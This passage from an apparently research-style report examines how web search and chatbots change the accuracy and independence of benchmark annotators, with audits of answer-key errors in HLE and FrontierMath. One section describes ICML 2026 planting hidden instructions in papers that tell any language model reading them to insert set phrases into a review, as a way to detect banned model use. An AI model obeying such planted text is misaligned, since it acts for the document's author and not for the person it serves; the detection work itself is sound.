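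The largest collection of evidence is less direct. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) pooled 49 studies with 100,434 participants and found that people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without a supervisor (95% interval 0.10 to 0.31), which would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. This figure is a poor guide to what happens when an organiser pays people to search, because unsupervised people may decide not to search, or may get help from a friend. If only one person in five searched and nobody else gained anything, the searchers would have gained a full standard deviation on average.

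Unsupervised testing may also change who does best. In an earlier version of their analysis, Steger and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.58 between supervised and unsupervised scores, though from just five studies. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) reports a high correlation among nearly 2,000 students who took both kinds of exam in the same semester. If the questions were hard to look up, an organiser recruiting validators through an online test would presumably choose mostly the same people as with a supervised one.

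| Test | Who answered | What they could use | Time per question | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Skilled non-experts | Any website, no chatbots | Over 30 minutes | Not measured | 34% |
| VCT (SecureBio) | Virologists, in their own specialties | Anything except language models and colleagues | 15 to 30 minutes | Not measured | 22.1% |
| Journal cases (McDuff and colleagues) | General internists | Search engines and medical references | About 7 minutes to revise | 15.9% | 24.3% |
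| Second-year exam (Davies and colleagues) | Medical students | Internet, journals and notes | About 1 minute | 72.1% | 85.7% |

### Why the gain varies

A search engine mainly supplies facts, so it helps most when a person lacks only a fact needed to answer the question. Steger and colleagues found significantly smaller effects on tests whose answers were hard to find online. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of intelligence tests, most of which involved reasoning. Five found no significant difference between supervised and unsupervised scores. One study varied how searchable the questions were, and unsupervised people scored higher only on the highly searchable ones.

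Davies and colleagues found that internet access raised students' scores only slightly more on recall questions than on others, though they had expected it to help mostly with recall. Scores rose by 15.7 points on questions that asked students to remember a fact and by 14.0 points on questions that asked them to understand or apply one. These gains are equal to 58% and 47% of the errors in the closed-book exam. The exam provides little evidence about long chains of reasoning, because students had only a minute for each question.

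The gain from web access should shrink as questions require more steps. If a person has an 80% chance of recalling a fact and a search makes it certain, their chance of answering a pure recall question rises by 20 points. If the question instead has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, they get it right 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Looking up the fact for one step raises this to 41% (0.8⁴), a gain of 8 points. The web would have to help with several steps to make a large difference, and it is difficult to search for the right method when a step requires choosing one.

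Even the right background information may not help much. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments, along with notes on the earlier research relevant to each. These notes raised language models' accuracy by about 3 points on average, while notes that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it. A separate group of human experts answered first without the specialists' notes and then with them, but their headline accuracy of about 20% does not separate the two rounds.

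People also need some knowledge to search well. One of McDuff and colleagues' clinicians found search adequate when they already had a good idea of the likely diagnoses, but when they did not, queries such as "infectious causes of headache" were not very helpful. Skilled non-experts working on GPQA questions often have the same difficulty, because they may not know the name of the method a question calls for. They are also less able to tell whether a page deals with the same problem or only a similar one.

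The web could therefore widen the gap between experts and non-experts on specialised questions, even though it narrows the gap on simple facts. This is consistent with Lipner and colleagues' trial, where the questions separated strong candidates from weak ones slightly better when physicians had the reference work (average discrimination rose from 0.34 to 0.39). Discrimination should have fallen if looking things up had substituted for knowledge.

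Under a fixed time limit, searching leaves less time for reasoning. The physicians with UpToDate needed about 40% longer per question. A GPQA expert validator who spends ten of a nominal 15 minutes searching has five left to solve the problem, which may be worse than not searching. With three hours, the same search would leave plenty of time for reasoning. Organisers who compare open-web and closed-book validators therefore need to decide whether to give both groups the same time.

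There is less evidence about pay. GPQA's bonuses seem to have encouraged non-experts to work for longer than the organisers had budgeted. Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants who answered written questions earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to keep searching. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a human baseline may be too low if people lack time, tools or incentives. But Steger and colleagues found no significant difference between high-stakes and low-stakes tests, according to Scherrer and colleagues' review. The people taking those tests were not supposed to search, so the result may not apply to annotators whose job is to do so.

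### When searching lowers accuracy

Web access can also make people less accurate. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (*The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, 2017) asked 60 university students whether each of ten medical treatments helped, did not help or had inconclusive evidence behind it. The correct answers came from systematic reviews of clinical trials. The students answered for some treatments without search results. For others, they saw a page of ten results, with either eight right and two wrong or two right and eight wrong.

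| Search results | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mostly right | 65% |
| None | 43% |
| Mostly wrong | 23% |

Students who saw mostly wrong results did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 33% of the time. Yet each page of results they saw contained two correct ones, at least one of them in the top three. When asked whether cinnamon helps with diabetes, 6 of 12 students who saw no results correctly answered that it does not, but none of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results did.

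The students could not type their own queries, and the researchers chose the mix of results, but the mix was realistic. Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for such queries described the treatment as helpful, so anyone who looked up an ineffective treatment could easily have found a page like the misleading ones in the experiment.

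When the search results were mostly wrong, students who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The 34% was still below the 43% that students in general scored without any results, although with so few answers this difference could be due to chance. Students who chose the opposite of the correct answer had clicked on results slightly less often than those who answered correctly (3.0 times against 3.7). Reading more may have helped, or more careful students may have been likelier both to read more and to answer correctly.

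People can also reach wrong answers when they choose their own searches. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked members of the American public to judge recent news articles and took the most common verdict of six professional fact-checkers as the right answer. In four experiments, encouraging people to search made them 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, an increase of about 6 or 7 percentage points. In a fifth experiment, which recorded the search results people saw, the effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources.

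Aslett and colleagues attribute this to *data voids*, topics with few reliable pages, where unreliable ones fill the search results. For example, a publisher may repeat a distinctive phrase in a false story so that anyone who searches for the phrase finds copies of the story. Specialised benchmark questions could have a similar problem without anyone trying to mislead. If only four pages mention a particular hummingbird bone and three of them repeat an old miscount of its tendons, a careful search will probably lead to the wrong number.

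Searching can also reduce belief in false claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after an internet search, and the average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These people already doubted the videos, which may have affected what they searched for. The pandemic had also attracted a lot of reliable coverage, but that can't fully explain the drop, because searching increased belief in pandemic articles in one of Aslett and colleagues' experiments.

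Whether searching helps a group depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right ones it spoils. If *p* is the share of people who are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that searching corrects and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*c* − *ph*

and rises only if *p* is below *c* / (*c* + *h*). In one of Aslett and colleagues' experiments, the same people judged a false article before and after searching. Of those who had first called it true, 5.8% switched to false, and of those who had first called it false, 17.6% switched to true. Leaving aside people who were undecided, searching at these rates would lower the accuracy of any group that was more than 25% right to begin with.

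In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer and its cited sources. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones, so *C* was much higher and *h* much lower. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. By the same formula, the system would have raised the accuracy of any group that started below about 92%.

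These thresholds are only illustrations, because better-informed people would correct wrong answers and spoil right ones at different rates. They do show why web access may not help experts even if it helps non-experts. A validator who would be right 90% of the time from memory has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose, so even a small *h* can cancel the gain. Nobody seems to have measured *h* for expert validators who search the open web on questions in their own field.

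### What a clean experiment would need

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned expert validators to answer hard benchmark questions with or without the web. Lipner and colleagues randomised practising physicians, but their exam questions took only a minute or two to answer, and the only resource provided was a single reference work. McDuff and colleagues used hard cases and allowed free searching, but had no group that reconsidered its answers unaided. Sehwag and colleagues came close by having experts answer hard questions in two rounds, but gave them prepared notes instead of letting them search.

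A controlled experiment would use items whose answers the researchers had established independently, for instance through long derivations that several specialists had checked. Each validator would answer a random half of the items closed-book and the other half with web access, so every item would have answers from both conditions without anyone attempting it twice. Pay and time limits would be the same in both conditions. A further group could work closed-book with extra time, as in Lipner and colleagues' trial, to separate the effect of searching from the effect of working longer.

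Some items should have an answer key that the researchers know is wrong, so that they can measure how web access changes both *a* and *b*. Ideally *a* would rise and *b* would fall. If both rose, validators would be picking up the same mistakes from the web as the question writers, and the higher agreement would not be evidence of a better key. The researchers would also have to log searches and block chatbots and copies of the questions, because otherwise they would partly be measuring how easily people can find ready-made answers.

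Running the same experiment with skilled non-experts would provide the control group that GPQA lacked. It would show whether a low score with web access means that searching doesn't help on these questions, or that it helps but people started with almost no relevant knowledge.

Cost is an obstacle, but not a prohibitive one. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 68% among experts at the usual 5% significance level would require about 560 answers in each condition. At $100 an hour and half an hour per answer, both conditions together would cost $56,000, a little under half of GPQA's budget. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 30% to 34% among non-experts, would cost more because it would take about 2,100 answers per condition. These figures are approximate because they treat all answers as independent. Comparing answers to the same items would reduce the number needed,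 while large differences in skill between validators could increase it.

An organiser who lacks the resources for this could still ask every validator to write down an answer and a confidence level before opening a browser, then record the final answer separately. This would take a few extra minutes per question and give direct estimates of how many wrong answers searching corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. A randomly chosen fifth of the validators could spend the same time reconsidering their answers without the web, to show how much of the change comes from reconsidering alone.

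## Shortcuts that web access opens

An annotator with web access can often give the answer in the key without solving the question or knowing the subject. When skilled non-experts do this, the question looks easier than it is. If expert validators copy an answer they found online, the organiser counts it as an independent one, so the key looks better confirmed than it is.

### Ways to reach the key without the expertise

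An annotator may paste the question into a search engine and find a page that prints it with its answer. Accuracy on such items rises to almost 100% whether or not the key is right. The chances of matching a sound key (*a*) and an unsound one (*b*) both approach 1, so agreement with the key no longer helps to estimate how many items are sound. The annotator is also repeating the writer's answer, so the two are not independent. Finding the paper or textbook passage behind the question is a milder problem. The annotator can still check that the writer copied the source correctly, but will miss any mistake in the source itself.

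Annotators with web access can answer multiple-choice questions by matching an option to a phrase on a page. If the question writer took the right option from a source and made up the others, a search for each option may return an exact match for only the right one. This raises accuracy without requiring annotators to understand the subject. Matching can also lower accuracy. If a question asks for the boiling point of water in La Paz, the correct answer is 88 °C, but a search for the boiling point of water will return far more pages with "100 °C". Annotators who search for the same words see mostly the same pages, so they tend to agree whether they are right or wrong.

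Searching can also help people rule out wrong options. Someone who rules out one wrong answer to a four-option question and guesses among the rest has a 33% chance of being right, and someone who rules out two has a 50% chance. GPQA's skilled non-experts scored 34%, so they could have reached almost that score by eliminating one option per question and guessing. Elimination also makes annotators agree more often. Two people who rule out the same two options and then guess will agree half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if they guess among all four.

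Annotators who submit a chatbot's answers are as accurate as the chatbot on those questions. The best models now answer about 95% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly. If non-experts asked such a model about one question in ten, their score would rise from 34% to about 40% (0.9 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.95), and the questions would look less Google-proof. On HLE, using a chatbot could instead lower validators' accuracy. HLE accepted only questions that several leading models got wrong, so a validator who consulted one of those models would probably have received a wrong answer and disputed a correct answer key.

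Chatbots also make annotators less independent of one another, because two validators who ask the same model are likely to repeat the same mistake, and even different models share many mistakes. If validators use a model to confirm the answer keys of a benchmark meant to test models, that model's answers influence the standard researchers later use to score it.

The AI-written summaries that many search engines show above their results have much the same effects, but annotators see them without asking. A validator who searches for the altitude of La Paz may see a complete answer to the question before opening any page, and may anchor on it as a reviewer would on a visible answer key. Two validators who type different queries may still read summaries from the same model, and both could honestly report that they had not used a chatbot.

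### Two validators and one mistaken page

Suppose a travel site drops a zero and gives the altitude of La Paz as 360 metres. Two physicists are asked for the boiling point of water there, and each separately finds the altitude on this site. Each calculates, correctly for that altitude, that water boils at about 99 °C, and picks 100 °C. The key also says 100 °C, because the question writer forgot about altitude. The organiser sees two experts who agree with each other and with the key, but both experts' answers depend on the same typing error. If the site had printed the right altitude, both would have chosen 88 °C.

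When two validators take their answer from the same web page, the organiser should count their answers as one piece of evidence. Suppose 80% of keys are right before anyone checks them (odds of 4 to 1), and a validator matches a right key 75% of the time and a wrong one 25% of the time. A match is three times as likely if the key is right, so it raises the odds to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance that the key is right. A second independent match raises them to 36 to 1, or 97%. But if the second validator took the answer from the same page as the first, the second match was certain given the first, and the odds stay at 12 to 1. If the question writer also used that page, even the first match adds nothing.

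A shared page can also make a correct key look wrong. If the key had been 88 °C, the correct answer, the same typing error would have led two validators to object. An organiser who requires a second dissenter, to protect writers from one reviewer's mistake, would then have flagged a sound item. No agreement statistic can reveal this problem, because it uses only the answers. The organiser has to know where each validator got the altitude.

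### How often annotators use language models

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) repeated a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk and estimated, from keystrokes and a classifier that recognises machine-written text, that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that around 30% did so on a similar task when they had no instructions about models. Asking workers not to use one, or making it harder by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. Summarising is among the easiest tasks to hand to a chatbot, so these figures are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

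Later measurements vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a five-minute survey about drones, run in the summer of 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted repeatedly, or who admitted to using a model. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

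The survey also showed how similar chatbot answers can be. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using a model, 16 named a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153. Six of the suspected users chose Alan Turing. An organiser who saw this much agreement on a factual question would probably take it as strong evidence for the answer.

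*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their records on Prolific. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1.0% of their 712,930 submissions. The heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate of AI use in submissions could be higher among these workers, most of whom also used other AI services whose histories the researchers did not see. The rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower, because the sample left out people who rarely or never use ChatGPT.

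The 1% offers benchmark organisers limited reassurance, because assistance was more common in submissions that paid more and took longer, and validating hard questions does both. About half of the assisted submissions involved factual recall, comprehension or reasoning, and about half involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Benchmarks use these last three formats, but Prolific's own detector for AI assistance screens only open-ended answers.

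No published study appears to have measured chatbot use among experts who validate benchmark questions. The closest evidence comes from peer review at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where reviewers worked either under a ban on language models or under a policy that allowed limited use. The organisers put reviewers under the ban only if they had chosen it or said that they would accept either policy. Three ways of measuring violations gave very different results:

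| Measure | Result under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the papers | About 1.5% of reviews flagged |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted to using a model |
| Text classifier | About half of reviews not classed as human-written |

The hidden instructions told any language model that read a paper to put two particular phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by the conference's organisers, reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people. The organisers rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those caught. But they note that the method was easy to evade and may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave a model the paper and pasted its output into the review.

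The survey and the text classifier come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Fewer than one in ten eligible people completed the survey, which excluded those the conference had already caught. The classifier makes mistakes, and it may not distinguish reviews written by a model from those only polished by one, although both broke the ban. Still, the ban had some effect. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, the classifier classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy.

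These reviewers were unpaid and often overworked, so paid validators may behave better. Polishing text was the most common use across both policies, so the 22.5% probably also includes reviewers who did only that, which broke the rule but would not harm an answer key. But these experts had agreed to the ban, and some risked having their own papers rejected. Validators who broke a similar rule would probably lose only a few hours' pay, so it would be unwise to assume that nearly all of them obey it.

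### Allowing the web but banning chatbots

GPQA and the Virology Capabilities Test both allowed the web but banned chatbots. That distinction was fairly clear when a chatbot was a separate website, but it is much less clear now that a search engine may answer the question itself. The ban on language models in ICML's *LLM Policy* covers every stage of reviewing, with an exception for "inadvertent use" in tools such as web search. The exception is reasonable for reviewers, who have to judge a whole paper, but someone answering a factual question may need only the summary above the search results.

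People can't avoid reading AI summaries that appear at the top of the page, so supplying a browser that hides them and blocks known chatbots works better than prohibiting them. The browser needs upkeep because search companies change their pages and new chatbots appear, and it doesn't stop validators from using a chatbot on their phones. It also can't remove ordinary web pages written by a language model, through which validators can still get a model's answer indirectly.

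A stricter option is to restrict validators to a fixed collection of journals, textbooks and databases. The organiser can enforce this on the supplied computer, but it no longer tests whether a question is Google-proof, because outsiders who can't answer it from the collection might still be able to answer it with a web search. Experts may also lose access to an obscure paper that settles the answer.

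If validators work on their own computers, a ban on chatbots depends mostly on their honesty. Conferences similarly still tend to trust peer reviewers to certify that they followed the policy or to disclose how they used a model, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). A ban is still worth having because some people will follow it, but with only a ban, an organiser cannot be confident that people produced the answers without a chatbot's help.

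### What organisers can do about it

Recording validators' browsing is probably the most useful measure for hard questions, because it can reveal both chatbot use and reliance on the same pages. In the La Paz example, a list of the web pages each one visited would show that both physicists had used the same travel site. The organiser could then ask one of them to check the altitude elsewhere, or send the question to a third validator.

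Simpler records are much less useful. Xu and Malkin counted how often people left the survey page, but frequent switching was a poor guide to who had used a model, with many false alarms and missed cases. It would be even worse for validators who are told to search the web. Recording doesn't necessarily deter people either. Xu and Malkin's consent form said they would record what participants typed and clicked, but they still flagged 84% on Mechanical Turk. When they disabled copy and paste for another group there, 14% of the responses arrived without keystroke data, which suggests some participants had tampered with the page.

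Organisers can require each validator to list sources and explain the answer. If validators report their sources honestly, it is easy to see when they used the same pages. Explanations help if someone checks them. For example, a physicist who writes "altitude 360 m" makes the error easy to spot. But a chatbot can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected chatbot answers were longer, more detailed and more polished than the others, so a hurried organiser might well prefer them. A short conversation where the validator has to defend one step of the argument would be harder to fake, but it takes up the time of two experts.

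Time checks can catch someone who clicks through twenty hard questions in ten minutes, but they don't reliably detect chatbot use. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots spent a median of 607 seconds on the survey, compared with 372 seconds for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that the suspected users were faster. Sehgal and colleagues also found that assistance was more common in longer submissions. A non-expert who spends half an hour on a GPQA question may have searched carefully, or may have asked a chatbot in the first minute and then done something else.

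Bonuses for correct answers reward cheating as well as effort. If a non-expert has a 34% chance of earning the bonus unaided and a 95% chance with a chatbot, using the chatbot nearly triples the expected bonus. Such a bonus works well only if the organiser can also detect violations and withhold payment. This seldom happens on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues could see both an explicit ban on AI and a payment decision for 60 assisted submissions, and researchers paid for all of them.

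The organiser usually has to define "correct" as matching the key, so a bonus for correct answers also rewards expert validators for guessing what the question writer thought. A physicist who knows that the answer is 88 °C but suspects that the writer forgot about altitude would earn more by choosing 100 °C. It would be better to reward validators for finding errors that a third expert confirms, or for accuracy on hidden test items with known answers.

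Supervised sessions offer the best protection against chatbot use, because a supervisor in the room, or one watching a shared screen and a camera, can see and stop most of it. Supervising non-experts need not be very expensive. With three people per question spending 35 minutes each, GPQA's 448 questions would take 784 hours of their time. Supervisors paid $30 an hour, each watching four people at a time, would cost about $6,000, or 5% of the benchmark's budget. Expert validators are harder to supervise because they are scattered around the world and fit the work around their jobs. A FrontierMath problem can take days, and few mathematicians would agree to have someone watch them for that long.

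Because a few people account for most chatbot use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across studies as well as checking individual responses. Leaving out the heaviest 5% of users would have reduced the share of assisted submissions from 1.0% to 0.4%. An organiser could supervise a sample of each validator's work and compare it with the rest. If someone matches the answer key on 80% of questions unsupervised but only 45% under supervision, the organiser has good reason to investigate, although the gap could be due to chance if the sample is small.

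### Finding the questions that people can look up

Organisers can also look for questions that web search makes easy and remove them. For HLE, Phan and colleagues first used language models to flag potentially searchable questions, which were those a model answered correctly with search tools but incorrectly without them. The models were GPT-4o mini, a version of GPT-4o with search, and Perplexity's Sonar models. People then checked each flagged question and removed any whose answers were easy to find on the web.

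The human check was necessary because models sometimes guess correctly. A model that guesses at random on a five-option question has a 16% chance of being wrong without search and right with it (0.8 × 0.2). About 600 of HLE's 2,500 questions are multiple-choice, so random guessing could have led to almost 100 of them being flagged even if searching didn't help. Correct guesses are much less likely on short-answer questions.

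Searchable questions that the filter missed are a greater concern. If the search models didn't find the right page or misread it, the question never reached the people checking by hand. Phan and colleagues report that leading models scored about the same on HLE before and after the procedure, but this doesn't show that the filter worked. The removed questions were ones that a model had failed without search, so removing them would make little difference to the scores of models that can't search. A better test would be to give skilled non-experts a sample of the remaining questions and see how many answers they could find online.

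Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, looked for a narrower problem, exact copies of multiple-choice questions. To test their software, they first had people search for 229 questions on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave, and counted a question as contaminated if any web page contained an exact copy. Another annotator repeated the search for 50 questions and reached the same result on 84% of them, so even checking whether a copy exists is not entirely reliable.

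The software sends the question and the answer marked correct to a search service, and a language model judges whether any result contains the same question. The best version agreed with the human verdicts on 71% of the questions (Cohen's kappa 0.44). When it reported a copy, it was right 86% of the time, but it found only about 56% of the copies that people had found. Balepur and colleagues attribute the misses partly to the search service, which returned only some of the pages that Google shows to the public. A reported copy is therefore fairly good evidence that the question is online, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it isn't.

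Even so, BenchMarker found copies of 47% of the questions it checked from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and 45% of those from MMLU, which consists largely of exam questions. The human search had found many exam questions on flashcard and tutoring sites. The audit did not cover GPQA or HLE. BenchMarker is also designed to ignore pages that contain the relevant knowledge but not the question, so it detects only copied questions, while HLE's filter can also catch a question whose answer is in an ordinary article.

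### Why "Google-proof" needs a date

Organisers usually test whether a question is Google-proof before they publish it, but publishing it can make it easier to look up. HLE's 2,500 questions are public, and Phan and colleagues print the one about the hummingbird bone in full. Anyone who now searches for its unusual anatomical terms is likely to find a page about HLE, and possibly the answer. HLE also invited the public to report errors, which improves the benchmark, but any online discussion of those reports gives later annotators more to copy.

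Suppose an organiser repeats GPQA's test with equally skilled non-experts, who can now find 20% of the questions online with their answers. If they still score 34% on the rest, their overall score will be 47% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.34), even though the questions require as much expertise as before. Expert validators who repeat an audit have a similar problem, because they may find the answer key, or someone else's objection to it, and repeat what they read.

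Questions can also become easier to look up without anyone copying them. A researcher may publish the experiment an HLE question relies on, or write a clear introduction to a method that previously appeared only in specialist papers. Search tools have changed too. GPQA's non-experts often had to guess the name of the method they needed, but someone today can describe the problem in ordinary words and get an answer from a language model. The best models score about 95% on GPQA Diamond, so many of its questions may no longer be Google-proof in practice, even if no web page contains the answers.

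GPQA's 34% therefore describes what skilled non-experts could do with the web of around 2023. HLE's filter similarly reflects the search models of early 2025, which newer systems have far surpassed. Organisers would have to repeat the test every year or so with current search tools to keep calling a benchmark Google-proof.

Keeping some questions private slows the decay. HLE's organisers hold back one private set and have built another from questions submitted after the release. If non-experts did much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, leaked answers would be the likely reason. But private questions are harder for outsiders to audit, so mistakes in their answer keys may take longer to find.

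## What later audits found

HLE's 2,500 questions are public, so outsiders can check its answer keys. At least three teams have done so, and all of them reported more faults than HLE's organisers had. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private, but its own audit found an error rate about eight times its first estimate.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, reported that 29% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed research. The margin of error was 3.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. Its team combined human review with AI-backed analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

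One question is how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the answer key lists one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials, and concluded that staff should use an ampule immediately. They suspected that the mistake came from a presentation slide that AI research tools also tended to find and repeat. An expert validator who searched the web might have found the same slide and agreed with the question's writer.

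Other objections were weaker. One HLE question is which of several foods biologists have recorded adult snakeflies eating, and its official answer is nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this, but the record could be in an old paper that is hard to find. The question's writer had also ruled out most of the other options because they occur only in New Zealand, where nobody has found a snakefly. A validator looking for the most plausible option might therefore choose nectar even if the evidence for it is poor.

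HLE's organisers later ran their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions and found the 18% disagreement rate described earlier. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement, a rule that Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's method. These figures account for much of the gap between HLE's overall rate of 15.4% and FutureHouse's 29%. Looking only at these subjects adds about 3 points, and counting a single dissenter adds 7. The remaining 4 points are about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error, so they could be due to chance, but they could also reflect its different standard of evidence. This breakdown is rough because the two teams didn't check the same set of questions.

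A team at Alibaba reviewed the whole benchmark for *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged whether each question was well posed and its answer key correct, and several language models each attempted it eight times. Alibaba's own experts used this evidence to accept 668 questions (27%) unchanged. For questions that looked faulty but repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions (46%). They put the other 689 (28%) in an "uncertain" set.

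The 73% of HLE questions that were revised or left uncertain are not all known to be faulty. Some of the revised questions needed changes only to the rationale, which doesn't affect scores. The uncertain set includes questions that Alibaba's team lacked the expertise to judge. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a doubtful question about classical ballet would have gone into the uncertain set even if its answer key was right.

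The models' scores give a better estimate of the share of questions that changed. *HLE-Verified* reports that scores on the text-only questions typically rose by 7 to 10 points after the revision. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording or key had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up 26% of the set (the overall rise divided by the rise on the changed questions, or 9.95 / 38.04). The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

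About a quarter of HLE's text-only questions apparently needed a correction to the question or the answer key, and the uncertain set may contain more faults. Many of the corrections did not involve a wrong answer. In computer science, 95% of the defects in question wording were errors in notation or formatting that obscured the meaning.

In biology and medicine, the reviewers judged the answer key invalid for 38% of the questions they had not accepted unchanged. If they accepted 27% of the questions in these subjects unchanged, the same share as for HLE as a whole, about 28% of all biology and medicine keys were wrong. This is very close to FutureHouse's figure, even though the teams used different standards. The true share could be higher or lower, because the acceptance rate in these subjects may differ from the average.

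The models also did better on the corrected questions than on the benchmark as a whole. Grok 4.1, the weakest of the seven, scored 43% on the corrected questions and 29% overall. HLE's difficulty filter probably explains part of this, because it let through easy questions with wrong keys, which models could get right once the keys were corrected. But Alibaba also used language models to suggest repairs. If experts sometimes accepted a model's wrong answer as the new key, other models that make the same mistake would score higher.

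Some corrections are also open to argument. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One HLE question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. The original answer was less than 1, because the two steps run slightly different calculations on the hardware, which produces small numerical differences. Alibaba's experts changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. The question writer might have replied that the question was about real hardware, but the *HLE-Verified* procedure does not include a rebuttal from the original writers.

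| Check | Questions | Who judged them | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's organisers | 200 or 300 from all subjects | Auditors, with replies from writers | An objection that remained after the reply | 15.4% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Several experts per question | Disagreement by more than one expert | About 18% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Experts and AI tools | Direct conflict with published research | 29% |
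| *HLE-Verified* | Text-only, all subjects | Several teams of experts, with help from models | A correction to the question or key | About 26%, inferred from scores |

### FrontierMath: from 5% to 42%

Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. They compared this to the error rate in ImageNet and other major benchmarks, and said Epoch AI was expanding its reviews and its rewards for finding errors.

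In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% of the originals had errors. The error rate was 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% in Tier 4, the hardest group. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board.

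During the human review, Epoch AI found new errors as well as filtering out false alarms. A third of 350 is about 117, so even if every flag in May was valid, Epoch AI found errors in about 30 more problems before June. Further AI checks or human reviewers may have found them, but either way the first round of flags had missed at least a fifth of the faulty problems.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 in April, before the corrections, and 72.5% in June, after them. The article attributes most of this rise to the corrections, which is plausible. A score of 35% on 50 problems is about 18 correct answers. If the model also solved 8 of the 12 corrected problems, it would have 26 out of the remaining 43, or 60%. Even solving all 12 would give it only 70%, so chance or different test settings may also have contributed.

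The first estimate of 5% was most likely low because the second reviewers missed most of the errors. An unlucky sample doesn't explain it. Besiroglu and colleagues don't give the sample size, but even if the reviewers had found one error in just 20 problems, the 95% Wilson interval would reach only 24%. The reviewers may also have had a more lenient standard for what needed correction. FrontierMath has grown since then, but Tier 4, the later addition, has slightly fewer errors than the rest, so adding it doesn't explain the increase.

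This is understandable, since a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve and a reviewer may only have checked that the writer's solution looked right. Language models couldn't help much in 2024, when the best solved less than 2% of the problems. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1 to 3 in the corrected version. When a model that strong gives a different answer from the key, it is worth having a mathematician recheck the problem.

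### Estimating how many errors reviewers miss

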